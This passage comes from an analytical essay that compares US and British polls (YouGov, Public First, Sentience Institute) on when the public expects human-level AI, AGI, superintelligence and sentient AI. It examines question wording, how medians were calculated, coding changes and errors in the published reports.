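The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is easier to interpret, because YouGov kept the population, the wording and the order of the answers the same. The total fell from 60% to 54%, slightly more than the 5.5 points that chance would explain. "Not at all likely" rose from 9% to 14%, also more than chance would explain. The fall from 63% in 2023 to 54% in 2026 is well outside the margin of error. Americans were, if anything, less inclined to think that AI would surpass them than they had been three years earlier, even though AI systems had become much more capable.

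The share of respondents who used AI tools at least once a day rose from 12% to 18% between the 2025 and 2026 polls. Regular use may have made people more aware of AI's mistakes. Hostility to AI also grew, with 24% expecting its effects on society to be very negative, up from 17%. People who dislike a technology may be reluctant to call it intelligent, but doubts about AI's intelligence could equally have made people dislike it, or both changes could have a common cause.

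Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. In 2026 this was question 22, and earlier in the survey YouGov had asked respondents to compare AI with professionals. Each person rated today's AI on 15 abilities, drawn at random from a list of 22, then rated how they expected it to do in ten years on another 15. For today's AI, more people answered "better" than "worse" on only four of the 22: translating languages, creating software, predicting the weather and recommending content. On the rest, including surgery, judging court cases and stand-up comedy, more people thought AI was worse.

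Respondents had given some 30 ratings, many of them unflattering to AI, before they reached the question about intelligence. Those earlier questions could easily have lowered, by a few points, the share who expected AI to become more intelligent than people. YouGov could test this by asking a random half of a future sample the intelligence question first. Without such a test, a real fall in expectations and an effect of the earlier questions are both plausible.

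### What "eventually" leaves out

An "eventually" question doesn't measure when people expect something to happen. Suppose ChatGPT had led everyone who expected AI to overtake people in the 2080s to expect it in the 2040s instead. They could all have answered "very likely" before and after. The total was about as high for AI in 2023 and 2025 as it had been for computers in April 2022, but people may still have come to expect this decades sooner.

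The curve *F*(*t*) that Zhang and Dafoe fitted to the 2018 answers helps to show what is missing. It gives the chance that a machine arrives within *t* years. A person who answers an "eventually" question reports only the level that the curve approaches when *t* becomes very large, and nothing about how fast it rises. (The curves that Zhang and Dafoe used all approach 100%, so their method assumed that everyone thought high-level machine intelligence would come in the end. The 23% who told YouGov in 2023 that AI was unlikely to overtake people suggest that many don't think so, though the two questions set different standards.)

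For the same reason, "not very likely" doesn't mean "late". Someone might give AI a 40% chance of overtaking people by 2035 and think that if it hasn't happened by then, it never will. That person would probably answer "not very likely", yet has much more reason to prepare soon than someone who is certain it will happen, but not before 2200.

In YouGov's dated question about computers, from the same month, 19% chose a future period before 2050 and 20% chose a later one, which suggests how wide a range the word can cover. If the people who answered "likely" on 3 April split the same way, about half had in mind something more than 25 years away.

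Rethink Priorities pointed out that YouGov's question about the likelihood of extinction had no time limit, so respondents might have had the very distant future in mind. In its own poll, 9% of respondents thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so for within 50 years. It set no time limit for the intelligence question, though one would probably have made a similar difference there.

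The ten-year ratings in the 2026 poll are the closest thing to a version of that question with a date. Only 28% expected AI to be better than professionals at scientific research in a decade, and 33% expected worse. For diagnosing medical conditions, the figures were 31% and 34%. More people expected AI to be better than worse on only five of the 22 abilities: the four from the present-day list and predicting the stock market. Yet 54% of the same sample thought that AI already was or probably would become more intelligent than people. Many of them must have been thinking of a date after 2036, or of a standard for "more intelligent than people" that AI could meet without outperforming doctors and scientists.

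The second possibility is plausible because YouGov didn't say which people it meant. In July 2026, YouGov asked whether AI could currently think better or worse than the average person, and 33% chose better (*Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*). That is more than three times the share who had answered "already" in the spring. The answers also varied with the kind of thinking, with 44% rating AI better than people at questions that need factual knowledge but only 25% at questions that need creativity. Even with a date attached, the April 2023 question would have combined forecasts about quite different levels of ability.

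## In which decade? Public First's British and American polls of March 2023

Public First asked people to choose the decade in which they expected human-level AI. It polled 2,003 British adults online from 8 to 14 March 2023 and 2,052 American adults from 8 to 19 March. *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Murphy, 2023) gives the American sample as 2,053, one more than the published tables. The median answer was 2030–2039 in Britain and, by the usual way of counting, 2023–2029 in the United States.

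Americans expected human-level AI sooner than Britons did, but the difference was probably smaller than the decade or so this suggests. Most of it came from people who thought human-level AI already existed.

### The question and what came before it

Public First asked when an AI "as smart as a human" was likely to be "first developed". The words "first developed" make the criterion easier to meet in one respect, since a single laboratory system would count even if nobody else could use it. Respondents had to decide for themselves which human to compare the AI with, and on which abilities.

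In Public First's American tables, this question comes straight after nine imaginary news stories. People said how surprised they would be if a credible source reported each one within the next five years. The stories included a bestselling novel by an AI, a car factory with no human workers and robot soldiers in combat. In the last story, a chatbot claimed to be conscious and asked its programmer to free it. 34% of Americans said they would be either not very surprised or not at all surprised by that.

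If the tables follow the order of the questionnaire, people were asked when AI would be as smart as a human just after imagining nine dramatic advances, all before the spring of 2028. That may have led some to choose earlier dates. It is less likely to explain a difference between the two countries, because the British poll included similar news stories.

### The American answers

| Answer | Share | Running total |
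|---|---|---|
| Already happened | 28% | 28% |
| 2023–2029 | 14% | 42% |
| 2030–2039 | 14% | 56% |
| 2040–2049 | 7% | 63% |
| 2050–2059 | 6% | 69% |
| 2060–2069 | 2% | 71% |
| 2070–2099 | 1% | 72% |
| 2100–2199 | 0% | 72% |
| After 2200 | 1% | 73% |
| Never | 9% | 82% |
| Don't know | 17% | 99% |

Few Americans thought that human-level AI was possible but a long way off. Only 4% chose a date after 2059, while 9% chose "never". Most people who doubted that it would come soon either doubted that it would come at all or didn't want to guess.

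Of the Americans who gave an answer, 84% thought that human-level AI already existed or would exist by the end of 2059, the expert forecast that Dupont and colleagues used for comparison.

### Where the American median falls

The running total is 42% by the end of 2029 and 56% by the end of 2039, so the median across all respondents is in the 2030s. This treats people who answered "don't know" as if they had chosen a date later than everyone else's, but it does show the date by which half the public expected human-level AI.

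Here is how that compares with other ways of counting:

| Who counts | Halfway mark | Total by end of 2029 | Total by end of 2039 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 42 | 56 | 2030–2039 |
| Everyone except "don't know" | 41.5 | 42 | 56 | 2023–2029 |
| Everyone except "don't know" and "already" | 27.5 | 14 | 28 | 2030–2039 |
| Only people who chose a future date | 22.5 | 14 | 28 | 2030–2039 |

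(Because of rounding, the halfway marks in the middle two rows could be half a point lower.)

Only one of the four methods puts the median before 2030, and it does so by half a percentage point. Rounding may have shifted each published percentage by up to half a point, so the national figures alone can't show whether the median is before 2030.

Multiplying each subgroup's percentage in the same table by the subgroup's weighted size, then adding the results, gives a total in which some of the rounding errors cancel. For men and women, this comes to 28.1% for "already" and 14.4% for 2023–2029. Together that is 42.5%, about one percentage point above the halfway mark of about 41.4%. The six age groups give almost exactly the same figures. So among people who gave an answer, the median was before 2030.

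That lead is smaller than the margin of error, and two thirds of the people in the early group thought human-level AI had already arrived, so they weren't making a forecast.

### British figures in the American report

The main text of the American report by Dupont and colleagues gives a median of 2030–2039 and an "already" share of 21%, which contradicts the report's summary. Both figures and the sentences around them appear word for word in their British report.

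Public First almost certainly used the British report as a template and missed a paragraph when updating it. It missed other things too. The American summary says 63% of people want to ban AI tools from exams and 41% from homework, which are the British results, while the main text gives 55% and 36%. The notes describe weighting by "social grade", a British classification based on occupation, although the American tables list race, education and state. The summary also puts the public's expected date earlier than the one implied by prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but the later passage says the two match.

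The American table settles the matter, since it shows 28% for "already". Anyone who quotes 21% for Americans is quoting Britons.

### How far apart were the two countries?

According to the reports, 21% of Britons polled said human-level AI already existed, and the median answer was 2030–2039. A year later, Dupont and colleagues added that 49% of Britons in the 2023 poll had expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s.

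Since 49% is less than half, the British median would fall after 2039 if everyone were counted. Public First must have left some people out to get 2030–2039, presumably those who answered "don't know". The same method gives 2023–2029 for Americans, so the two published medians are comparable. Counting everyone also puts the American median earlier, in the 2030s, compared with the 2040s or later for Britons. The medians match only if the American one includes "don't know" answers and the British one excludes them.

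But "one period earlier" could mean anything from a few months to well over a decade. If the dates expected by Americans who chose 2023–2029 were spread evenly across those years, the American median was around mid-2029. If equal numbers of Britons chose 2023–2029 and 2030–2039, as in the United States, and 17% didn't know, the British median would be around mid-2034, about five years later. If a quarter of Britons didn't know, it would be late 2031. These rough estimates suggest a gap of a few years rather than a decade.

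It is more informative to separate the people who thought human-level AI had arrived from those who expected it later:

| | US 2023 | UK 2023 | US 2024 | UK 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already happened | 28% | 21% | 28% | 20% |
| Still to come, by the end of 2039 | 28% | 28% | 27% | 27% |
| *Total by the end of 2039* | *56%* | *49%* | *55%* | *47%* |

(The middle row is the total minus the "already" share, so rounding could make it wrong by a point.)

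In both years, the share of people who expected human-level AI to arrive between the poll and the end of 2039 was the same in the two countries. The totals differed only because of the "already" answers.

This doesn't quite prove that Britons and Americans had the same expectations about the future. Some of the Americans who answered "already" might have chosen an early date if that answer hadn't been available. Among those who did not answer "already" in 2023, 39% of Americans and 35% of Britons chose a date before 2040. Americans may therefore have been slightly more inclined to expect human-level AI soon, though the difference is about as large as chance could produce.

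The "already" answers also complicate the comparison with prediction markets. Dupont and colleagues describe the British median as matching the markets' date in the 2030s. But people who bet on when something will happen assume that it hasn't happened yet, so a fair comparison would leave out everyone who thinks it has. Without those answers, the American median is in the 2030s, though only by about half a point. In Britain, 79% of respondents did not answer "already", and 28% chose a date before 2040. Those 28 points would be more than half of the dated answers, putting the median before 2040, only if at least 23% of Britons answered "don't know". If the share was closer to the American 17%, the British median was in the 2040s or later, and Britons expected human-level AI later than the markets' date.

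### Why did more Americans answer "already"?

A 7-point difference between samples of this size is far more than chance would produce, since the margin of error is about 3 points.

The release of GPT-4 probably had little to do with the gap between the two countries. British interviews ended on 14 March, the day OpenAI released it, while American interviews went on for another five days, so some Americans could have answered after seeing or reading about a much better model. But when Public First repeated the polls in 2024, people in both countries had been hearing about GPT-4 for a year, and the gap was 8 points.

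Experience with chatbots doesn't explain the gap either, because 33% of Americans and 32% of Britons said they had used ChatGPT. Britons also weren't generally more skeptical about what machines could do. 66% of them thought that AI could play chess at a human level, compared with 54% of Americans, and 67% said they wouldn't be surprised by a car factory run entirely by robots within five years, compared with half of Americans. Britons were less willing to call AI as smart as a human, but even that depended on the question. When asked which animal's intelligence was closest to that of the most advanced AI, 27% of Britons and 29% of Americans chose a human adult.

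Careless answers may be part of the explanation. "Already" is at the top of the list in the published table, where hurried respondents are most likely to click. The polls also asked which animals can feel pain, which provides a crude check for carelessness. In Britain, 97% answered that dogs can, compared with 93% in the United States. Some of the rest may have been sincere or unsure, but the difference suggests that up to 4 more Americans than Britons in every hundred weren't paying attention. Even if all of them had picked "already", that would explain only 4 of the 7 points, and they more likely picked a variety of answers.

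These explanations leave at least 3 points, and probably more, unaccounted for. Perhaps Americans were more likely to take "smart" to mean knowing a lot of facts, or had heard bolder claims about AI. The polls provide no way to test either idea.

### Britain before ChatGPT

Public First had asked Britons about human-level AI once before. In a poll of 2,011 adults on 8–11 February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, Public First (2022) showed people a list of 14 possible events and asked which were likely in their lifetime. Twenty-two percent chose "Artificial Intelligence reaches a human level of intelligence". When asked which events on the same list were unlikely in the next century, 20% chose it. At least 58% therefore chose it neither time.

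Comparing the 22% with the 49% who, a year later, expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s may be misleading. Most British adults can expect to live until 2039, so the figures appear to show that belief in human-level AI more than doubled after ChatGPT came out.

The format of the 2022 question makes that comparison worthless. In a note to their British report, Dupont and colleagues warn that "select all" questions tend to produce low figures, because people don't tick everything they agree with. In 2022, for example, only 38% of Britons ticked the election of a woman as US president as likely in their lifetime. Among people aged 18 to 24, who could expect to see a dozen or more presidential elections, the figure was 33%. It is hard to believe that the other two thirds thought it unlikely, and only 14% of that age group ticked it as unlikely to happen in the next century.

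The order of the events is more useful than the percentages, since people who tick too few boxes probably do so across the whole list. Human-level AI came fifth out of 14, roughly level with nuclear fusion becoming a major source of power (23%) and ahead of a cure for cancer (14%) and a permanent base on Mars (9%). The poll also asked which of the events people had thought likely when they were children or teenagers. Only 14% chose human-level AI, so it had become more plausible to them over their lives, whereas a cure for cancer had fallen from 27% to 14% and flying cars from 17% to 8%. People may remember their childhood views as closer to their present ones than they were. But well before ChatGPT, Britons evidently didn't regard human-level AI as one of the more fanciful items on the list.

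They don't seem to have had a particular date in mind, however. The event was likely "in your lifetime" according to 26% of people aged 18 to 24 and 23% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults can expect to live some 40 years longer, so if people had been comparing an expected date with their own life expectancy, the younger group should have ticked it much more often. (Older people might have had earlier dates in mind, but in the American poll of 2023 they chose dates before 2040 less often than the youngest adults did.)

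### A year later

Public First repeated both polls in the first half of 2024 with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). The British sample again had more than 2,000 adults, according to ITIF's press release *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024).

The totals for the end of the 2030s barely changed in either country. Dupont and colleagues present the American totals, 55% and 56%, as the share of people who thought human-level AI would arrive by then. The 56% is only partly a forecast, because it adds together the answers "already", 2023–2029 and 2030–2039, and about half of those people thought human-level AI had already arrived.

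Changes of 1 or 2 points are well within the margin of error, which is about 3 points for the British comparison. Meanwhile, the share of people who had used ChatGPT more than once rose from 20% to 35% in the United States and from 19% to 43% in Britain. The share who thought AI was developing faster than they had expected rose from 42% to 51% among Americans and from 38% to 54% among Britons.

Those last figures are hard to reconcile with the unchanged dates. Someone who finds that AI is progressing faster than expected ought to expect human-level AI sooner. Perhaps the people who were surprised didn't revise their dates, or others moved theirs later and canceled out the change. Many people may also have been surprised by how quickly AI had spread rather than by how intelligent it was becoming.

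Because a year had passed between the polls, stable percentages can also mean two different things. Some people may have a calendar date in mind, such as 2035. Others may always think of human-level AI as about 15 years away, so their date becomes a year later every year. In the American poll, 14% of respondents chose the ten years from 2030 to 2039, an average of 1.4 points for each year. If everybody had kept the same number of years in mind, the total by the end of 2039 would have fallen by about 1.4 points between the polls. The actual falls were 1 point and 2 points. Samples of 2,000 are too small to distinguish this from no change, but the difference would be obvious over five or ten years.

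The 2024 polls had a new question about when an AI would be at least ten times as intelligent as a human. In Britain, 39% expected this by the end of the 2040s. Dupont and colleagues describe "around half the public" as expecting an AI significantly smarter than a human in the 2040s. The two statements agree if the second leaves out people who didn't know, as the medians do, and if those people made up about 22% of Britons. The 39% would then be half of the remaining 78%.

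It isn't clear what ten times human intelligence would be. IQ scores rank people against one another, so someone with a score of 1,000 wouldn't be ten times as intelligent as someone with a score of 100. Respondents could have thought of speed or memory, in which computers had surpassed people far more than tenfold decades earlier, or simply read "10x" as "much more". Fewer people answered "already" than for human-level AI, and somewhat more answered "never", so they did treat it as a harder standard. Still, 39% expected it by the end of the 2040s, not far below the 47% who expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. If these were mostly the same people, many of them expected AI to go from matching humans to far surpassing them within a decade or so.

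## In how many years? The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey

The Sentience Institute asked Americans to type in a number of years, whereas Public First asked people to choose a period from a list. The Sentience Institute's median answers in 2023 were two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI, superintelligence and sentient AI.

The order of the estimates is also odd. The public seemed to expect AGI three years before human-level AI, although the two terms mean nearly the same thing. It also seemed to expect superintelligence in the same year as human-level AI, which would only match people.

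### The samples

The institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is mostly about how people think they should treat AI. It defines sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". The institute gave its main questionnaire to American adults in 2021, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it also ran a one-time supplement on AI risk and safety with a separate sample. Only the supplement included questions about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence.

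| | Main 2021 | Main 2023 | Supplement 2023 | Main 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | Nov–Dec 2021 | Apr–May 2023 | May–Jul 2023 | Nov–Dec 2024 |
| Respondents | 1,232 | 1,169 | 1,099 | 1,099 |
| Effective sample | 942 | 1,109 | 1,082 | 1,023 |
| Asked when AI would be | sentient | sentient | AGI, human-level, superintelligent | sentient |

(The effective sample, which allows for the precision lost to weighting, is so much smaller in 2021 because those answers needed heavier weighting.)

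Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues describe the first three surveys in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), an early version of a paper they published in 2025. Midway through each questionnaire, the researchers told people to answer "Agree" to one item, and they removed anyone who did not.

The short medians probably aren't due to an unusual sample, since the supplement's respondents answered two repeated YouGov questions much as YouGov's own respondents had. In both the supplement and YouGov's April 2023 survey, 69% supported a six-month pause in AI development. The supplement's respondents were slightly more worried that AI might end the human race, with 52% concerned compared with 46% in YouGov's poll.

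### How the answers became medians

All four timing questions began "If you had to guess, how many years from now do you think". They ended like this:

| Rest of the question | 2023 median |
|---|---|
| "that the first artificial general intelligence will be created?" | 2 years |
| "that the first human-level AI will be created?" | 5 years |
| "that the first artificial superintelligence will be created?" | 5 years |
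| "that robots/AIs will be sentient?" | 5 years |

(The main questionnaire also asked in how many years the welfare of robots and AIs would be an important social issue.)

In the 2023 survey, respondents entered 0 if they thought the event had already happened and −1 if they thought it never would. They could not answer "not sure". To calculate the medians, Pauketat and colleagues counted "already" as zero years and left out the "never" answers.

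Both choices lower the median. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* gives the breakdown needed to calculate by how much for sentient AI: 20% answered "already", 10% answered "never" and 70% gave a future date. The median among people who gave a future date was ten years. Counting the "already" answers as zero years lowers it to five.

Excluding the "never" answers leaves 90% of respondents, so the halfway mark is 45%. The "already" answers account for 20%, so the median would be five years or less if another 25% chose five years or less. That is 36% of the 70% who gave a future date. Counting the "never" answers as later than every date would put the median between five and ten years.

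For the other three events, the paper's text gives only the medians, with the rest in a chart, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a quarter of the people counted had typed 0 for AGI. The median would then be two years if a third of the others typed 1 or 2, even if the remaining two thirds all expected AGI later. In that case, the headline "Americans expect AGI in two years" would describe only a minority of the people who forecast a date.

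Public First's March 2023 poll of Americans is a useful comparison for human-level AI. Excluding "never" and "don't know" leaves 73% of respondents, half of which is 36.5%. Since 28% answered "already", the median falls about 60% of the way through the 2023–2029 answers. If those answers were spread evenly over the period, the median date was about four years after the poll.

The institute's figure of five years for human-level AI is close to another pollster's result when both are calculated the same way. Most of the apparent disagreement between "five years" and "the 2030s" comes from how the analysts treated the "already" and "never" answers. The two-year median for AGI is harder to explain.

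### Why did AGI come first?

It can't be because different people answered, since the same 1,099 respondents got all three questions in the supplement. (The figure for sentient AI comes from the main 2023 survey, so the fact that it is also five years means less.)

However, the medians don't cover the same people, because the researchers dropped "never" answers separately for each question. Someone who typed 5 for human-level AI and −1 ("never") for superintelligence counts toward the first median but not the second. If superintelligence drew more "never" answers, its median excludes more skeptics and is earlier than it would be with them included. This could explain why superintelligence appears to arrive no later than human-level AI. It could also explain the early date for AGI, but only if people were more likely to answer "never" for AGI than for human-level AI.

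#### Round numbers

People who have to guess a number of years tend to choose 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. When few people choose 3 or 4, a small change in the answers can move the median from 2 to 5. For example, if nobody chooses 3 or 4, the median is 2 when 51% of the answers are two years or less, and 5 when 49% are. A shift of two people in a hundred would then look like a three-year difference.

Round-number answers can also hide a difference between the two questions. If 20% of people answer exactly 5, the median is five years whenever between 30% and 50% give a smaller number. The medians for human-level AI and superintelligence could therefore be identical even if considerably more people gave human-level AI a date within four years than gave superintelligence one.

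#### What people took "AGI" to mean

"Human-level" and "superintelligence" both give some idea of how capable the AI has to be, but "general" doesn't. Someone unfamiliar with the term might take it to mean AI that can do many different things, and in the summer of 2023 it was reasonable to think that ChatGPT was close to that. On that reading, it makes sense to expect AGI before human-level AI, because a system can be versatile without being as capable as people.

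Many respondents probably had no fixed meaning in mind. In Morning Consult's April poll, four in ten had heard little or nothing about AGI. The Sentience Institute's survey had no "not sure" option, so such people had to type an answer, and some may have chosen a small number because it was easy to type.

Other parts of the questionnaire may have influenced respondents. Pauketat and colleagues didn't define AGI, but they defined "robots/AIs" as "intelligent entities built by humans" and gave examples that included "computer programs that solve problems". After reading that, some people could have taken "artificial general intelligence" to be a grander name for the same broad category, much of which already existed.

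Respondents had also answered questions about AI risk and safety before the forecasts, probably including whether they supported banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Some may have read "that is smarter than humans" as a description of all AGI, which would set a high standard for AGI. Others may have read the phrase as picking out one kind of AGI, implying that some AGI isn't smarter than humans. The second reading would encourage an earlier date for AGI.

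The matching dates for human-level AI and superintelligence could also reflect a real opinion. Computers already had far better memories than people and worked far faster, so someone might think that a machine able to reason as well as a person would immediately be superintelligent. But the medians alone can't show how many people thought this way, because the person in the middle for one question may not be in the middle for the other.

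#### What the data can test

Pauketat and colleagues have published the individual answers, so researchers can check several of these explanations, most directly by comparing each person's answers for AGI and human-level AI. If most people gave the same number for both, then the three-year gap comes from a small group near the middle, and rounding is a good explanation. If many people gave AGI an earlier date and few gave it a later one, they were treating AGI as an easier standard. If large numbers disagreed in both directions, guesswork is more likely. It would also be useful to know how many people expected superintelligence *before* human-level AI, an order that is hard to make sense of under any usual definition.

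Researchers could remove the effect of the "never" answers by recalculating the three medians using only people who answered all three questions with a date or "already".

Familiarity is harder to test, because the supplement had no question on whether people had heard of AGI. It did have questions on whether they had heard of GPT-4, DeepMind, neural networks and other real things in AI, mixed with three decoys: "Talos Systems", "Amari" and "a singular classifier". People who recognized several of the real names and none of the decoys were probably better informed than most. If their median for AGI were much closer to their median for human-level AI, that would suggest the two-year figure came from people guessing at an unfamiliar term. It wouldn't be proof, because informed people may also have different views from others.

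Nobody in the supplement saw a definition of AGI, so the data can't show how a definition would have affected the answers. Finding out would take an experiment in which a random half of the sample saw one.

#### The two-year forecast from late 2026

The two-year forecast, made in the summer of 2023, ran to the summer of 2025. If AGI means one system that can hold a conversation, write code and answer questions on almost any subject, the forecast was right, or even too cautious, since GPT-4 could already do much of that at the time of the survey. Two years was too short if the term means AI that can learn and do any mental task a person can. The best systems of mid-2025 still failed at some things that most people find easy, and even those of late 2026, which are extraordinarily good at mathematics and programming, do some open-ended work worse than skilled people. The survey didn't define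 AGI, so there is no correct way to score the forecast. We can say only that it looks much less foolish than it would have if AI had stalled in 2023.

### Did people expect sentient AI sooner in 2023 than in 2021?

Sentient AI is the only one of the four events that the institute asked about both before and after ChatGPT's release. The median estimate was ten years in 2021 and five in 2023, with "already" counted as zero and "never" left out in both years.

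The institute's own publications disagree about how to describe this change. In their report on the main 2023 survey, Pauketat and colleagues write that expected timelines shortened "by 3 years", immediately before giving medians that are five years apart, and add that the change wasn't statistically significant. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, the share answering "already", the share answering "never" and the median among people who gave a future date all changed significantly, with *p* below 0.001. (That means a difference so large would turn up by chance less than once in a thousand times if opinion had stayed the same.)

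The "3 years" is probably a slip. The disagreement about significance may come from testing different quantities, since the paper separates the "already" answers from the future dates. The choice of test also matters a lot because, as Pauketat and colleagues note in the 2021 report, many respondents put sentient AI very far in the future. A few answers in the thousands of years can dominate an average, so a test based on averages might miss a shift in the middle of the distribution.

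A bigger problem is that the institute changed the answer codes between the two surveys:

| Meaning | Code in 2021 | Code in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Already happened | −1 | 0 |
| Will never happen | 0 | −1 |

The researchers corrected for this when they prepared the 2021 data, and Pauketat and colleagues call it a "minor wording change". But it matters if some respondents didn't read the instructions carefully, because "how many years from now" naturally makes 0 mean "now". Anyone in 2021 who typed 0 to mean "now" was recorded as "never" and excluded from the median, which raised it. In 2023 the likelier mistake was typing 0 to mean "no chance", which was recorded as "already" and lowered the median. Both mistakes would create an apparent shift toward earlier dates even if nobody had changed their mind.

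There are signs that this happened. A separate question asked whether any existing robots or AIs were sentient, with the answers "yes", "no" and "not sure". In 2023, 19% answered "yes", which was not a significant change from 2021. But the share answering "already" to the question about years changed significantly over the same period, presumably upward. If more people had come to believe that sentient AI existed, both shares should have risen.

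In response to another question, 24% of people in 2023 said AI could never be sentient, but only 10% entered the code for "never" when asked for a number of years. Some of those who considered sentient AI impossible must therefore have typed something else, either a date or a zero. The supplement used the same format for AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, so stray zeros could have lowered those medians too.

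Some of the change was probably real. The main questionnaire also asked how likely it was that AI would be sentient within 100 years, a question that involved no special codes. The average answer rose from about 60% in 2021 to 64% in 2023, a statistically significant increase. This suggests that people became modestly more inclined to expect sentient AI, not that they halved their estimates of how long it would take.

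Researchers could use the 2021 data to determine how much the codes mattered by counting the people who typed 0, officially meaning "never", but also answered "yes" when asked whether sentient AI already existed. If there are more than a handful, the ten-year median for 2021 is too high.

### The 2024 survey

The institute asked the supplement's questions about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence only once, so there are no later AIMS medians to compare with the 2023 medians of two and five years. It asked about sentient AI again in late 2024, but *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) focuses on how the choice of online panel affects the results and doesn't discuss any change in the median for sentient AI.

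Other answers suggest that beliefs about sentience stayed fairly stable. Before weighting, 17% of the 2024 sample thought that sentient AI already existed, compared with a weighted 19% in 2023. The share who thought AI could ever be sentient was 35% in 2024, compared with 38% in 2023. If the median for sentient AI did fall sharply in 2024, it fell without many more people believing that such AI existed or was possible.

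The researchers also gave the questionnaire to 1,510 people from Prolific, the research site that Rethink Priorities had used in April 2023, which makes the comparison with the usual sample relevant to other polls. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Of the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample, and 11% thought that sentient AI already existed, compared with 17%.

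Weighting might not remove such differences. Pauketat and colleagues tried to explain the gaps on six broader measures of attitudes to AI, and found that age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI accounted for little of them. Unmeasured factors, or complicated interactions between factors, may explain much of the rest. Rethink Priorities adjusted its estimates for demographics and party, so a similar bias could remain in its results. The direction of any such bias is hard to guess, because Rethink Priorities asked about intelligence rather than sentience, and its "already" share of 10% was higher than YouGov's 6%.

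## Polls in Britain and across several countries

Most of the direct evidence from outside the United States is British. The most detailed is Public First's poll of March 2023, in which 21% of Britons said that human-level AI already existed. YouGov first asked Britons about the intelligence of robots well before ChatGPT's release, and asked them about AGI in December 2023. The main published findings of several larger international surveys in 2023 are about risks, regulation and trust, not about when AI might match people.

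### British views of robots

YouGov's *How intelligent Brits think robots are* is the counterpart of the American robot tracker. Twice a year, between 1,968 and 2,022 British adults pick the statement about robots that they most agree with. Each wave includes about twice as many people as an American one, and the margin of error is a little over 2 percentage points for a share near 50%.

In an early YouGov poll that seems to have used much the same question, 21% of Britons thought robots had already overtaken humans in intelligence, 38% thought they would in time, and 20% doubted that they ever would. The poll probably dates from 2018 or soon after, because YouGov's article mentions a survey it ran for the trade union Community and the Fabian Society, a think tank. That survey included a question for workers about the ten years "from now to 2028".

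The October 2023 figures come second-hand from TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023), a short item on a British news site. It cites the tracker as finding that 50% said robots would be more intelligent in the future, 19% said the opposite and 18% didn't know.

| Answer | Early poll (about 2018) | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots already are more intelligent | 21% | 13% at most |
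| They will be in the future | 38% | 50% |
| They never will be | 20% | 19% |
| None of these, or don't know | 21% | 18% to 31% |

The ranges are necessary because TruePublica gives no figure for "already". It describes the remaining 13% as people who thought neither statement applied. But according to Our World in Data, the American tracker also offers an "already" answer, which refers to "most robots". If the British tracker does too, some of the 13% must have chosen it.

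If both sets of figures are right, the "already" share fell by at least 8 points, too much to be chance, and the "in the future" share rose by 12. Had ChatGPT persuaded people that machines had caught up with them, the "already" share would probably have risen. A change of wording might explain the drop. If the early poll asked about "robots" and the tracker about "most robots", someone thinking of a single impressive machine could have answered "already" only to the first. People may also have become harder to impress as voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners became ordinary.

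Two polls about five years apart can't show when opinion changed, so they are a poor test of ChatGPT's effect. Comparing the tracker's 2022 and 2023 waves would be a much better test. The share who ruled out robots ever surpassing people, however, was about a fifth in both polls.

Britons became more aware of AI between 2022 and 2023. In their review of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues cite a government survey in which the share who had never heard of AI fell from 11% to 5%, and the share who said they could explain the term at least partially rose from 56% to 66%. In American polls too, awareness rose quickly while expectations changed little.

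The British tracker has the same problem with the word "robots" as the American one, and YouGov's early poll suggests how large it is. When shown a list of technologies and asked which were robots, 61% of people included driverless cars and automated vacuum cleaners, but only 49% included machines that provide companionship, "such as Alexa or Siri". ChatGPT is closer to Siri than to the other examples. If people judged it the same way, about half of them would have left it out when they thought about how intelligent robots were.

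Dreksler, Law and colleagues also describe a British survey, from 2019 or earlier, in which a quarter of respondents thought that "AI" simply meant robots. For those respondents, replacing "robots" with "AI" in the question would make no difference.

### YouGov's AGI poll of December 2023

YouGov polled 2,082 British adults about AGI on 1–4 December 2023. Its article on the results defined AGI broadly, as AI that can do any intellectual task that people or animals can. Of those polled, 43% thought human-level AI would make society worse and 26% thought it would make society better. Half thought AGI would be good for businesses, while 57% thought it would be bad for workers.

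YouGov's questions were about the consequences of AGI, and it reported nothing on how likely people thought AGI was or when they expected it. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can still have a view on whether it would be good, so the 43% figure isn't evidence that Britons thought human-level AI was coming. A question about timing in the same poll could have shown whether the people who feared AGI were also the ones who expected it soon.

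YouGov also asked how comfortable people were with AI at three levels of intelligence:

| AI compared with the average person | Comfortable | Uncomfortable | Neither, or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Human-level | 37% | 50% | 13% |
| More intelligent | 26% | 60% | 14% |

(The last column is what remains after the two published figures.)

Comfort fell by 10 points between AI less intelligent than humans and human-level AI, and by another 11 between human-level AI and AI more intelligent than humans. The similar drops suggest that people were steadily less comfortable with more intelligent AI and didn't see human level as a special threshold, which might have produced a sharper drop on one side.

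YouGov's article treats the third level, AI more intelligent than the average human, as superintelligence. That is a low standard, since roughly half of all people meet it. The 60% figure therefore measures discomfort with AI much less capable than one that far surpasses the most capable people. Discomfort with that stronger form of superintelligence could well be greater.

The article also puts ChatGPT in the lowest category, on the grounds that its makers designed it for a narrow range of tasks. Some respondents would have disagreed, since a fifth of the Britons in Public First's poll thought human-level AI already existed. They may have been judging software they already used, while others were imagining something far more powerful.

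### What the international surveys asked

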